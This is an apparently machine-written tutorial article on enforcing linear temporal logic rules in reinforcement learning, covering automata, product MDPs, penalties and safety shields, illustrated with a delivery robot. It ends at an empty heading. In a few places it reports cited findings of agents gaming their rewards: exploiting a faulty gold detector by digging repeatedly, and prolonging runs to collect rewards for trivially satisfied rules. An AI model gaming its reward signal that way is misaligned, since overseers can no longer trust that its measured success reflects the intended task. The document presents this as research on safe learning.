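# Constraining Reinforcement Learning Agents with Linear Temporal Logic: Methods That Need the Transition Function and Norm-Guided Alternatives

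## Reinforcement learning, temporal rules and the transition function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number it receives after each action. Engineers apply the method to robots, traffic control and games, and they often also want the agent to follow rules, such as staying out of an area or recharging before the battery runs out. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about how events unfold over time. Many methods use LTL rules to constrain reinforcement learning agents, and a good number of these need the transition function, which gives the probability of each next situation after each action. In practice that function is often unknown. Norm-guided agents are an alternative that doesn't need it, because they learn from experience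 which actions lead to violations.

### States, actions and labels

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The transition graph shows which transitions have non-zero probability, but not how likely each one is.

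A policy assigns an action, or probabilities over several actions, to every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 often makes later rewards count for less.

Bare states do not include the facts that a rule such as "never enter the restricted area" refers to, so a labelled MDP attaches to each state the basic facts that hold there. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, defines the labelling as a function from states to sets of these facts and adds that software can compute a state's labels when the agent enters it. This helps when there are too many states to list in advance.

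### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from "start" to "goal". The short route runs along the edge of a restricted area, and the long route avoids it.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | short | edge | 1 | 0 |
| start | long | detour | 1 | 0 |
| edge | forward | goal | 0.9 | 10 |
| edge | forward | restricted area | 0.1 | 0 |
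| edge | back | start | 0.95 | 0 |
| edge | back | restricted area | 0.05 | 0 |
| detour | forward | goal | 1 | 6 |

An episode, meaning one run from start to finish, ends when the agent reaches either the goal or the restricted area. There is no discounting. The label "restricted" holds only in the restricted area, and the rule is "never enter the restricted area".

Going short and then forward earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, while going long earns 6. Turning back at the edge is worth at most 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, so it does not change the choice. An agent that maximises reward therefore takes the short way and breaks the rule in one run out of ten. The agent has learned correctly, since the short way is optimal for this reward. Keeping the rule would lower the average reward by 3 per run, and nothing in the reward gives the agent a reason to accept that loss.

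### Q-learning: values without probabilities

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the standard example of learning without a transition function. The agent keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action. The entry is an estimate of the total reward that follows if the agent takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each step yields a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′, and the agent then adjusts a single entry:

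Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and is zero if s′ ends the episode. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

Suppose the table starts at zero, α is 0.1, and the robot goes forward from the edge. If it reaches the goal, the entry for (edge, forward) rises from 0 to 1. A second success raises it to 1.9. On the third try the robot slips into the restricted area and earns nothing, so the entry drops to 1.71. These updates don't use the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which affect the entry only through how often each outcome occurs. Over many runs, about nine updates move the entry towards 10 for every one that moves it towards 0, so it ends up near 9.

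Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) recall in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* that, with finitely many states and actions and a suitable learning rate, Q-learning's table converges to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Dynamic programming calculates the same values exactly from a known transition function. Someone who knows the function can calculate 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 without moving the robot. Q-learning has to drive the robot along the edge repeatedly to learn the same value, and some of those drives end in the restricted area.

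The finished table of expected rewards, even if accurate, also does not show which actions respect the rule. The entry for (edge, forward) would still be 9 if the action carried no danger and always earned a reward of 9, so the one-in-ten risk cannot be recovered from it.

### Why a penalty is a poor substitute for a rule

Subtracting a penalty w whenever the robot enters the restricted area can fix this, but choosing a large enough w requires knowing p, the chance of slipping at the edge. The learning method was supposed to work without that probability. The short way is worth 10(1 − p) − pw, which falls below 6 once w exceeds 4/p − 10. The penalty therefore has to be above 30 for p = 0.1, and above 390 if a better floor cuts p to 0.01.

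For this robot, one could probably set a very large penalty without worrying about p, but harsh penalties can stop an agent from learning its task. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained agents to cross a small grid-world island. Stepping into the water brought a penalty and ended the episode. Early failures led the plain agent to rate nearly every state as bad. It ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ran out, and did not consistently reach the goal. An otherwise similar agent that also received its distance from the nearest water learned to complete the task.

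In some cases, also, no penalty works. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes a choice between two actions. The first passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The second usually reaches the goal cleanly, but with probability p the agent gets stuck in a bad state for ever. If the aim is to reach the goal without touching a bad state, the second action is better for every p below 1, because the first always fails. With a reward of 1 for the goal and a discount factor of 0.8, a penalty above 0.16 per bad step produces the right choice at p = 0.1, but no penalty does at p = 0.3. The agent adds up expected bad steps, and at p = 0.3 the chance of endless bad steps outweighs the certainty of one, so a larger penalty favours the wrong action even more. With these numbers, penalties stop working at p = 0.2. The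 remedy is to penalise only the first bad step, which requires the state to record whether a bad step has already happened.

A more systematic approach, the constrained MDP, keeps reward and harm separate. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost within a limit d. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the field's prevailing framework. If the robot incurs a cost of 1 for entering the restricted area and d is 0.05, the best policy is to toss a coin at the start of each run to choose between the short and long routes. The average reward is then 7.5, and one run in twenty breaks the rule.

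A common way to find such a policy is to train the agent to maximise reward minus λ times cost, raising the weight λ while the cost exceeds the limit. For the robot, λ would hover around 30, the break-even penalty from earlier. Nobody has to work out this value beforehand, but the agent finds it by incurring costs.

In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply this scheme to temporal logic. They monitor LTL rules automatically, turn violations into costs and adjust the weight of those costs during training. (PPO, proximal policy optimisation, is a widely used learning algorithm.) In two simulated environments, Zones and CARLA, their method consistently reduced violations and kept performance competitive, but reducing violations is weaker than ruling them out. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish limits on expected cost from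 constraints that must hold at every step, such as a torque limit on a robot arm, where one excess can ruin the hardware. The robot's rule must also hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such constraints are hard for learning and that engineers often enforce them from outside, with a filter on the agent's actions.

### Rules about time

Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 as a way to state and verify how computer programs behave over time. Four operators do most of the work in it:

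- "Always": the robot is always outside the restricted area. This is the rule of the running example.
- "Eventually": the robot eventually reaches the goal, with no deadline.
- "Next": at the next step, the robot is on its charger.
- "Until": the lid of the parcel box stays shut until the robot is at the goal. In the usual reading the robot must also get there at some point.

The operators combine with each other and with "and", "or" and "not", so they can also express "whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually charges". Familiar learning problems are easy to write in this notation. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write the task of balancing a pole on a cart as "always up" and the task of driving an underpowered car out of a valley as "eventually goal".

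A rule in this form lets us rank policies by the probability that a run satisfies it. The long way scores 1 and the short way 0.9, and there is no penalty to tune. In Littman and colleagues' two-action example, the second action ranks higher under the rule "no bad state until the goal" at every p below 1, whereas a penalty that worked at one value of p failed at another.

The formula contains no probabilities, and anyone with the labels of a run can check whether the robot entered the restricted area without using the transition function. But the agent must choose each action before seeing its outcome, so choosing one that will keep the rule depends heavily on what the designer or the agent knows about the consequences.

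### Four grades of knowledge about transitions

In the case with the most information, the full transition function is known. One can then calculate, before the robot moves, that "forward" at the edge carries a risk of 0.1 and "back" a risk of 0.05. Hasanbeig and colleagues consider such complete knowledge often infeasible. In their example, a robot that takes the same action in the same state can get a different result each time because of its surroundings and its own mechanics.

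Sometimes only the transition graph is available. A floor plan and a description of the motors may be enough to draw its arrows. The graph shows that both actions at the edge can lead into the restricted area and that the long way cannot, but not that "back" is half as risky as "forward", or whether either risk is one in ten or one in a million.

In the definition that Yang and colleagues use, a simulator lets the learner pick any state and action and draw a next state as often as it likes, but does not reveal the underlying probabilities. Neither the simulator nor the graph is simply better, because samples give estimates of the probabilities, which the graph cannot, but can miss an arrow that the graph shows. For example, twenty draws of "forward" at the edge all come out safe with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%, and for "back" the figure is about 36%.

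The weakest form of access is experience in the real environment alone. The agent cannot choose which state to test. It continues from wherever its last action left it or returns to the start, so the robot has to drive to the edge before it can learn anything about "back", and every slip in the data is one that actually happened to it.

These grades describe what is available, while the terms "model-based" and "model-free" describe how an algorithm uses it. A model-based method plans with a transition function that it is given or estimates from data. A model-free method such as Q-learning learns values directly from observed steps, even if a perfect simulator produced them. An agent with only real experience can still be model-based if it estimates the transition function by counting where its actions lead.

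### Safety during training and safety of the finished policy

Calling an agent safe can mean that its final policy obeys the rule, or that the agent obeyed it throughout training. Mani and colleagues separately measure the violations that accumulate during training and those expected from the final policy. They observe that an agent without prior information will probably break its constraints while it explores.

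In the delivery robot example, a penalty of 100 gives the short route a value of 9 − 10 = −1, so a fully trained agent takes the long route and never breaks the rule. But until the robot first slips, every trip forward from the edge has earned a reward of 10, so its data give it no reason to avoid the short route. If it learns only from real experience, it must enter the restricted area at least once to discover the penalty.

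In realistic tasks, an agent can fail many times while it learns. Mani and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen to a target position and counted each dropped pen as a failure. Constrained policy optimisation, an established safe learning method, averaged 6,667 failures. In a simulator, these failures only use up computing time. For a physical hand, or a robot near people, that many failures could rule the method out, however good the final policy was.

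An agent that is kept safe during training may still learn an unsafe policy. A shield, a component that blocks or replaces dangerous actions, can keep an agent within the rule from its first step. But Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that in one early design the shield must always stay on, even after training, because it replaces the agent's unsafe actions with safe ones.

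## Writing the rule and tracking it with an automaton

Shields, costs and penalties all depend on a program that detects when the robot has broken its rule, so the designer has to write the rule in a form that a program can check. An automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the labels step by step, then tracks the rule's status.

### Syntax and meaning

An LTL formula describes a trace, which is the sequence of labels along a run. If the delivery robot goes from the start to the edge and slips, the trace is {}, {}, {restricted}. The grammar, as Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give it, is short:

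φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p stands for any basic fact, and longer formulas grow out of shorter ones.

| Formula | Reading | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| p | p | the label of step i contains p |
| ¬φ | not φ | φ is false at step i |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | both are true at step i |
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at step i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i to j − 1 |

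A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually φ", written F φ, is short for true U φ, and "always φ", written G φ, is short for ¬F¬φ. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) work as in ordinary logic, so φ → ψ is false only when φ is true and ψ is false. The delivery robot's rule is G ¬restricted.

Standard LTL is about infinite traces. For an episode that ends, one can let the last state repeat for ever.

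### Safety properties and bad prefixes

Once the robot has entered the restricted area, nothing it does later can undo the violation. But a robot that has not reached the goal after a million steps may still satisfy "eventually reach the goal." To make this difference precise, we call a finite trace a bad prefix for a formula if no infinite continuation of it satisfies the formula. A formula is a safety property if every trace that violates it starts with a bad prefix.

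A liveness property, by contrast, is one that every finite trace can still be extended to satisfy. Examples are "eventually goal" and "always eventually charge", which requires charging infinitely often. Some rules mix the two kinds. "The lid stays shut until the robot is at the goal" has bad prefixes, in which the lid opens before the robot gets there. But a robot that keeps the lid shut and never reaches the goal also violates the rule, and no finite part of that run proves the violation.

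In *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis*, Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017) use a simple test: a formula is a safety property if it contains no "until" and negations stand only directly in front of basic facts. Not every formula built from "next", "always" and "eventually" is a safety property. For example, "eventually p" (F p) is violated only by traces in which p never holds. Any finite prefix of such a trace can still be extended with a step at which p holds, which satisfies the formula, so there is no bad prefix. The test correctly excludes F p because it is shorthand for true U p, which contains an "until". The condition on negations excludes formulas such as ¬G p, which shows no "until" but means F ¬p.

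A program that waits for a bad prefix would never report a violation of "eventually p". The usual solution is to add a deadline. "Reach the goal within 20 steps" is a safety property, because the rule is definitely violated once the agent has taken 20 steps without reaching the goal. Zhu and colleagues remark that designers often need to specify a deadline anyway.

### Finite sequences

LTLf, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi introduced in 2013, applies the operators of LTL to finite traces. In LTLf, "eventually goal" is false for a run that ends without reaching the goal.

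However, some formulas change meaning in LTLf. "Always eventually charge" requires only that the robot is charging at the last step. "Eventually charge" can be satisfied at that step only by charging then, which also satisfies it at every earlier step. "Always next p" can never hold, because the last step has no next step. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) therefore adds a "weak next", which is true at the last step whatever formula it is applied to.

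LTLf can also express safety properties of endless runs if the formula must hold on every non-empty prefix, not just on the complete trace. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) restates the known result that LTLf, read this way, can express every safety property that LTL can.

### Hard rules and required probabilities

The designer must also decide how reliably the agent has to satisfy the formula φ. A hard rule must hold on every possible run. The alternative is to require that the agent's policy satisfy φ with probability at least λ, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write as P≥λ(φ). For the delivery robot, λ = 1 leaves only the long route, while λ = 0.95 also permits choosing between the two routes by coin toss, as in the constrained MDP with a limit of 0.05.

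With finitely many states and actions, making a safety rule hard is equivalent to setting λ = 1, because every bad prefix that can occur has positive probability. The two differ for "eventually" rules. If a door opens with probability ½ at each push, a robot that keeps pushing gets through with probability 1, although a run in which the door never opens is possible.

### A rule that needs memory

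The rule "never enter the restricted area" needs no memory, because the current state shows whether the robot is breaking it. Now suppose the robot delivers to a carpeted office in a building where the floor is sometimes wet. After crossing a wet patch, it must stay off the carpet until it has dried its wheels on a mat. The basic facts are "spill", "mat" and "carpet", and each place has at most one of them.

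An ordinary "until" would be too strong here, because it would oblige the robot to visit the mat at some point. "Weak until", written φ W ψ, drops that obligation. It is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, so φ must hold until ψ does, or for ever if ψ never does. The rule becomes:

G (spill → (¬carpet W mat))

An automaton can track the rule with three states: clear, wet and violated. It starts in "clear" and moves according to the label it reads.

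| Automaton state | spill | mat | carpet | no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | wet | clear | clear | clear |
| wet | wet | clear | violated | wet |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

If the robot drives through dock, spill, hall, mat, hall and office, where the dock and the hall have no labels, the automaton's states are clear, wet, wet, clear, clear and clear, so the robot has kept the rule. If the robot skips the mat and drives through dock, spill, hall and office, the states are clear, wet, wet and violated.

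Both runs end with the robot moving from the hall into the office. The move is acceptable in one run and a violation in the other only because of what happened earlier, so the current state alone is not enough to judge it.

### The product MDP

This is a problem for reinforcement learning because ordinary policies choose actions based only on the current state. Suppose the robot drives from the dock and reaches the hall directly with probability 0.8, or crosses a spill first with probability 0.2. In the hall, it can enter the office, which ends the episode, or go to the mat, from which it returns to the hall.

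A policy that observes only "hall" must act the same whether the wheels are wet or dry. If it always enters, it breaks the rule in one run out of five. If it always goes to the mat, it never delivers. If it enters with probability x at each visit, it breaks the rule with probability 0.2x and makes 1/x − 1 trips to the mat on average. At x = 0.1, it still breaks the rule in 2% of runs and averages nine trips to the mat per delivery. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) makes the general point that such policies may miss a required safety probability or perform worse than necessary.

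The remedy is to add the automaton's state to what the agent sees. In the product MDP, each state is a pair (s, q) of an environment state s and an automaton state q. The probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under action a is P(s′ | s, a) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading the label of s′, and zero otherwise. Actions and rewards stay the same. Five places and three automaton states make fifteen pairs, of which the robot can reach seven:

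| Product state | Action | Next product state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (dock, clear) | drive | (hall, clear) | 0.8 |
| (dock, clear) | drive | (spill, wet) | 0.2 |
| (spill, wet) | drive | (hall, wet) | 1 |
| (hall, clear) | enter | (office, clear) | 1 |
| (hall, clear) | dry wheels | (mat, clear) | 1 |
| (hall, wet) | enter | (office, violated) | 1 |
| (hall, wet) | dry wheels | (mat, clear) | 1 |
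| (mat, clear) | return | (hall, clear) | 1 |

The hall now appears as two states, (hall, clear) and (hall, wet). A policy can enter from the first and go to the mat from the second, so it commits no violations and makes only 0.2 trips to the mat per delivery. The rule depends on the robot's history, but the policy can now follow it using only the present state. Formally, Goodall and Belardinelli express the probability of keeping a safety rule as 1 minus the probability of ever reaching an unsafe product state. Given the transition function, one can then compute which actions are safe.

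If the robot might start on a spill, the automaton has to read the first state's label before the robot moves so that the starting pair accounts for that spill.

The automaton's own table has none of the probabilities in the last column of this table, so a program can track the rule using only the labels of the states the robot visits. Hasanbeig and colleagues rely on this in their model-free method, which never builds the product in advance. After each step, the program reads the new label and updates the automaton state, and the agent learns values for each pair of robot state and automaton state. But the automaton gives no warning of a violation, because it moves to "violated" only once the robot is already on the carpet.

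### Which automaton, and how large

A deterministic finite automaton is enough for safety properties and LTLf formulas. It has finitely many states, and each label leads from the current state to exactly one next state. For a safety property, the usual construction accepts exactly the bad prefixes, so its "accepting" states are the ones to avoid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) marks the safe states instead. For LTLf, the automaton accepts the finite traces that satisfy the formula.

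Full LTL needs an automaton that reads infinite traces, because no finite trace can settle "always eventually charge". A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if it passes through marked states infinitely often, here the state "charging now". If each label must lead to exactly one next state, a Büchi automaton cannot express every LTL formula. For "eventually the robot stays in the lab for good", it would have to detect the beginning of the final stay, which looks like the beginning of any other visit. Hasanbeig and colleagues use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which can jump from an initial part to an accepting part as a guess that the final stay has begun. The guess is wrong if the robot later leaves the lab. In the product, the jump becomes an extra action for the agent.

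The size of the automaton can be a serious obstacle. *A Tableau Construction for Finite Linear-Time Temporal Logic* (2019) turns a finite-trace formula of length n into an automaton with at most 2ⁿ states, but this automaton may have several next states for the same label. The standard method makes it deterministic by creating one state for each set of old states. This second exponential step raises the bound to 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is over four billion states for n = 5. Better algorithms cannot remove this growth in general. *From LTL to COCOA without Detours* (2024) cites a family of LTL formulas whose length grows in proportion to n, but whose smallest deterministic automata of a Büchi-like type have doubly exponentially many states.

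These are worst cases, and the carpet rule needed only three states. But Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler note in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that the product grows exponentially with the number of rules when each has its own automaton. Ten rules with three states each would multiply the number of environment states by up to 59,049. Their agents avoid storing a table of that size by passing the automaton states to a neural network as additional inputs.

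### Mistakes in the formula

Writing the formula is harder than LTL's short grammar makes it look. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people to translate English sentences into LTL. Students on a logic course got 47% of the answers wrong, and researchers who already knew LTL, most of them in formal methods, got 28% wrong. The most common error was leaving out the "always" operator.

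In the carpet rule, that error leaves spill → (¬carpet W mat), which applies only to step 0. The robot starts at the dock, where there is no spill, so every run satisfies the formula trivially. The log then shows no violations, which looks like success. A correct formula produces the same log if the label "spill" never occurs, perhaps because someone misspelled it in the program. It therefore helps to count how often the automaton enters "wet" and to test it on a sequence that should break the rule.

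Rewarding the agent for compliance makes trivial satisfaction more harmful. Neufeld and colleagues recall that an agent can then prolong its run to collect rewards for obeying a rule that is not in force, so they penalise violations instead.

Other errors are easier to notice. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, left out the "if … then" in one translation. If "and" replaced the arrow in the carpet rule, the robot would have to stand on a spill at every step, and every run would fail at the dock. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found language models accurate enough to be useful in practice, though they often reversed the implication in one requirement.

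A formula can also be wrong by one time step. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) gives the example of a rule that an agent may not revisit a place until it has seen a second place or 10 steps have passed. In the usual semantics, "until" includes the present step, so a formula that requires "not here until …" at the moment of the visit is already false unless a "next" delays the requirement by one step.

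A formula can also express exactly what the designer meant and still allow the robot to do nothing. A robot that never leaves the dock never breaks the carpet rule, so a run with zero violations and zero deliveries is a sign of this problem. The task reward normally gives the agent a reason to move, but not if the rule takes absolute priority. In an example from Neufeld and colleagues, a self-driving car whose highest priority is avoiding collisions stays in the garage because every trip carries some risk. A delivery deadline would rule out standing still, and lowering the required probability of compliance below 1 would allow a small risk.

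If the rule lacks a needed exception, the automaton instead records violations that a supervisor would approve of. Suppose the robot should cross the carpet with wet wheels during a fire alarm. The designer can replace ¬carpet with (¬carpet ∨ alarm), which lifts the ban only while the alarm sounds. But each further exception requires another edit to the formula, and *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* found requirements about permission and exclusion substantially harder to translate than plain conditions and responses. Obligations and permissions also raise more fundamental problems for temporal logic.

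### Wrong labels

Even a correct formula fails if the labels are wrong. Labels are usually exact in a simulator, but a physical robot has to get the label "spill" from a sensor or an image classifier. According to *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), the vast majority of recent work that uses LTL or similar task descriptions with neural networks ignores labeling errors.

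Even an accurate sensor can be misleading when the fact it detects is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office grid in which 2 of 108 cells contain a coffee machine. The sensor signals 99% of the time in a cell with a machine and 1% of the time in any other cell. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, the ratio of true detections to false alarms is only 1.98 to 1.06, so a signal is correct about 65% of the time.

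Such errors persist because the automaton carries its state from step to step. If the robot's camera misses a spill, the automaton stays in "clear" and the robot may drive wet onto the carpet without any recorded violation. A false "mat" reading after a real spill has the same effect, because it returns the automaton to "clear". A false "carpet" reading in the state "wet" moves the automaton to "violated", which it never leaves. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is 63%.

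Agents can also learn to exploit the errors. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) tested several methods on a task in which the agent digs for gold with an imperfect gold detector. With one method, agents usually exploited the detector's mistakes by digging in the same square repeatedly. Treating every reading above a threshold as true worked while errors were small but failed whenever an error exceeded the threshold.

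Parac and colleagues keep a probability for each state of the machine that tracks the task, so an uncertain signal changes the probabilities without making any state certain. For the carpet rule, if the automaton was certainly in "clear", a spill reading that is 65% reliable would change the estimate to 65% "wet" and 35% "clear". To calculate this, the designer has to know how often the sensor errs and how common spills are, but still doesn't need to know where the robot's actions lead.

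## Computing permitted actions from a known transition function

An automaton registers a violation only once it has happened, so preventing one requires working out beforehand where each action can lead. A shield uses this calculation, usually done on the product MDP, to block actions that fail a test. Designers use two main tests. The stricter one blocks an action if chance could still lead to a violation whatever the agent does afterwards, and it requires only the transition graph. The more lenient one blocks an action if it makes a violation too likely, so it also requires the transition probabilities.

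### Treating the environment as an opponent

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues apply the stricter test in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treating the environment as the agent's opponent in a game. The agent picks an action, and the environment picks whichever possible outcome is worst for satisfying the rule. Every possible violation counts equally, however unlikely it is, so the game requires the transition graph but no probabilities.

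A program solves the game by removing states in rounds:

W₀ = all states in which the rule is not yet broken

Wₖ₊₁ = all states in Wₖ that have at least one action whose possible next states all lie in Wₖ

The procedure stops when a round removes no states. The remaining set W, called the winning region, is a fixed point of the procedure. From every state in W, the agent has an action that keeps it in W, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action if all its possible next states are in W. The computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025).

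For the delivery robot, W₀ contains start, edge, detour and goal. The first round removes the edge, because "forward" and "back" can both end in the restricted area. The start stays because "long" leads to the detour, and the second round removes nothing. The shield therefore blocks "short", although driving to the edge breaks no rule in itself.

The carpet rule works the same way on the product MDP. The pair (hall, wet) stays in the winning region because the robot can still dry its wheels there. The shield blocks "enter" in (hall, wet) and permits it in (hall, clear).

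A simpler filter, which checks only whether the next state could break the rule, allows "short". It detects the problem only at the edge, when the robot has no safe action left. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in probabilistic logic shielding, which doesn't need a complete model but typically looks only one or a few steps ahead.

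The graph may also be rough. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank that must never run dry or overflow. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and every valve setting has to last at least three seconds. Nobody needs to know how the flow varies within these limits. The limits and the rule together produce a game with 602 states. The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres. It also stops the agent from closing an open valve when the tank holds between 3 and 4 litres.

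### Computing the smallest achievable risk

In many environments every action carries some risk, so the game has no winning region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) instead computes the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after each action.

Let vₕ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within h steps from state s. It is 1 if the rule is already broken in s. For all other states, value iteration starts from v₀(s) = 0 and repeats two calculations:

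rₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · vₕ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′

vₕ(s) = the smallest rₕ(s, a) over all actions a available in s

The first line gives the risk of an action, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The second picks the safest action. One can stop at a fixed horizon h or continue until the values settle near the smallest solution of v(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′).

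After one step, the edge has a value of 0.05, the smaller of 0.1 for "forward" and 0.05 for "back". All other states except the restricted area are still at 0. At h = 2, "short" from the start now has a risk of 0.05, while "long" still has none. The start keeps its value of 0 because the robot can choose "long". Going back from the edge still has a risk of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, so nothing changes after that.

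| State | Action | Lowest later risk | Game | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | short | 0.05 | blocks | blocks | permits |
| start | long | 0 | permits | permits | permits |
| edge | forward | 0.1 | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| edge | back | 0.05 | blocks | blocks | permits |
| detour | forward | 0 | permits | permits | permits |

With a threshold of 0.01, the shield blocks "short" while the robot is still at the start, with no danger in sight. This requires the probabilities 0.1 and 0.05 from the transition function.

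The table uses a fixed threshold, as the review by Könighofer and colleagues does. The shield that Jansen and colleagues tested instead compares each action's risk with that of the safest action available. It permits action a if δ · r(s, a) ≤ v(s), where the designer picks δ between 0 and 1. The shield permits only the safest actions at δ = 1 and every action at δ = 0. At the robot's edge, δ = 0.5 permits both actions, because "forward" is exactly twice as risky as "back". At the start, any δ above 0 blocks "short", because "long" carries no risk. This shield always permits at least one action, but it sets no upper limit on the risk.

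### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by handing it a list of permitted actions. The agent then learns in an MDP from which the unsafe actions are missing. Or the shield can wait for the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. (A normative supervisor, which reasons from explicit norms, can also filter actions.)

Könighofer and colleagues point out that several common learning algorithms, including PPO, have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes the first arrangement easy to build. The second suits algorithms without such a version and agents that have finished training, but it can distort what an agent learns during training. Suppose the robot picks "short" at the start, the shield carries out "long" instead, and the robot earns 6. If the program credits the 6 to "short", the robot learns to rate both actions equally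 and may choose "short" once someone switches the shield off. The review recommends crediting the reward to the action that the shield carried out.

According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the shield must stay on after training even if the program penalises the rejected action. The paper also lets the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. This interferes less with the agent's preferences and allows one step to update the values of several actions.

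Either way, a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs still converges, because the environment and a fixed shield together form another MDP. For rules that depend on past events, this argument holds only if the agent observes the shield's state as well as the environment's.

### Small risks that add up

At a threshold of 0.06, the shield lets the robot repeatedly start along the short route and turn back at the edge. Each round carries a 5% risk of a violation, so the probability of a violation within ten rounds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The shield allows this because it computes the risk of each action assuming the robot will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but the robot keeps returning to the short route.

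With the rewards used so far, a trained robot would not shuttle, because shuttling earns nothing. But if the designer added a reward of 0.5 for each visit to the edge, perhaps for taking a photograph, endless shuttling would earn 0.5/0.05 = 10 on average, compared with 6 for the long route. The best policy under the shield would then end in the restricted area with certainty.

Könighofer and colleagues discuss the same problem with a four-step example. At each step the agent can choose a safe action or one that fails with probability 0.1, and the total risk must not exceed 0.1. A threshold of 0.1 per action permits the risky choice every time, so the total risk can reach 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%. A shield could instead permit the risky action only once, but the researchers describe shields of this type as conservative and hard to compute. Such shields also restrict the agent after earlier risks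 that turned out well. Forbidding the risky action altogether works here, but in other examples it would leave the agent with no permitted action. Könighofer and colleagues therefore keep the per-action threshold and accept that the total risk can exceed the limit.

A stricter variant, which Jansen and colleagues mention but did not test, assumes that the robot makes the worst later decisions instead of the best. The risk of "short" then rises to 1, because the robot could shuttle forever, so a threshold of 0.06 blocks "short". They warn that such a shield can become too restrictive or leave no permitted action.

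A deeper reason why none of these designs is fully satisfactory is that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the total risk and leave alone every policy within that limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, and their proof amounts to the following example. An agent is sent at random into one of two rooms, each with probability 0.5, and in either room it can choose a fatal or a harmless action. The total risk may be at most 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both leads to certain death. When the agent chooses the fatal action in one room, the shield has no information about what it would have chosen in the other. If the shield permits the action in both rooms, a policy that chooses it in both will exceed the limit. If the shield blocks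 the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that chooses it only in that room and is therefore within the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore try shields that record the agent's history. A pessimistic shield assumes the riskiest behaviour wherever it cannot observe the agent, and loosens its restrictions after enough safe actions. In their experiments it permitted the same actions as the game. An optimistic shield adds up the risks taken so far and allows only the safest actions once the sum passes the limit. It gives only a weak guarantee, and it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. They also construct safe shields that permit more actions as they process recorded or new runs. These were much more permissive than the other safe shields, but they can need many histories.

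### Rules without a final violation

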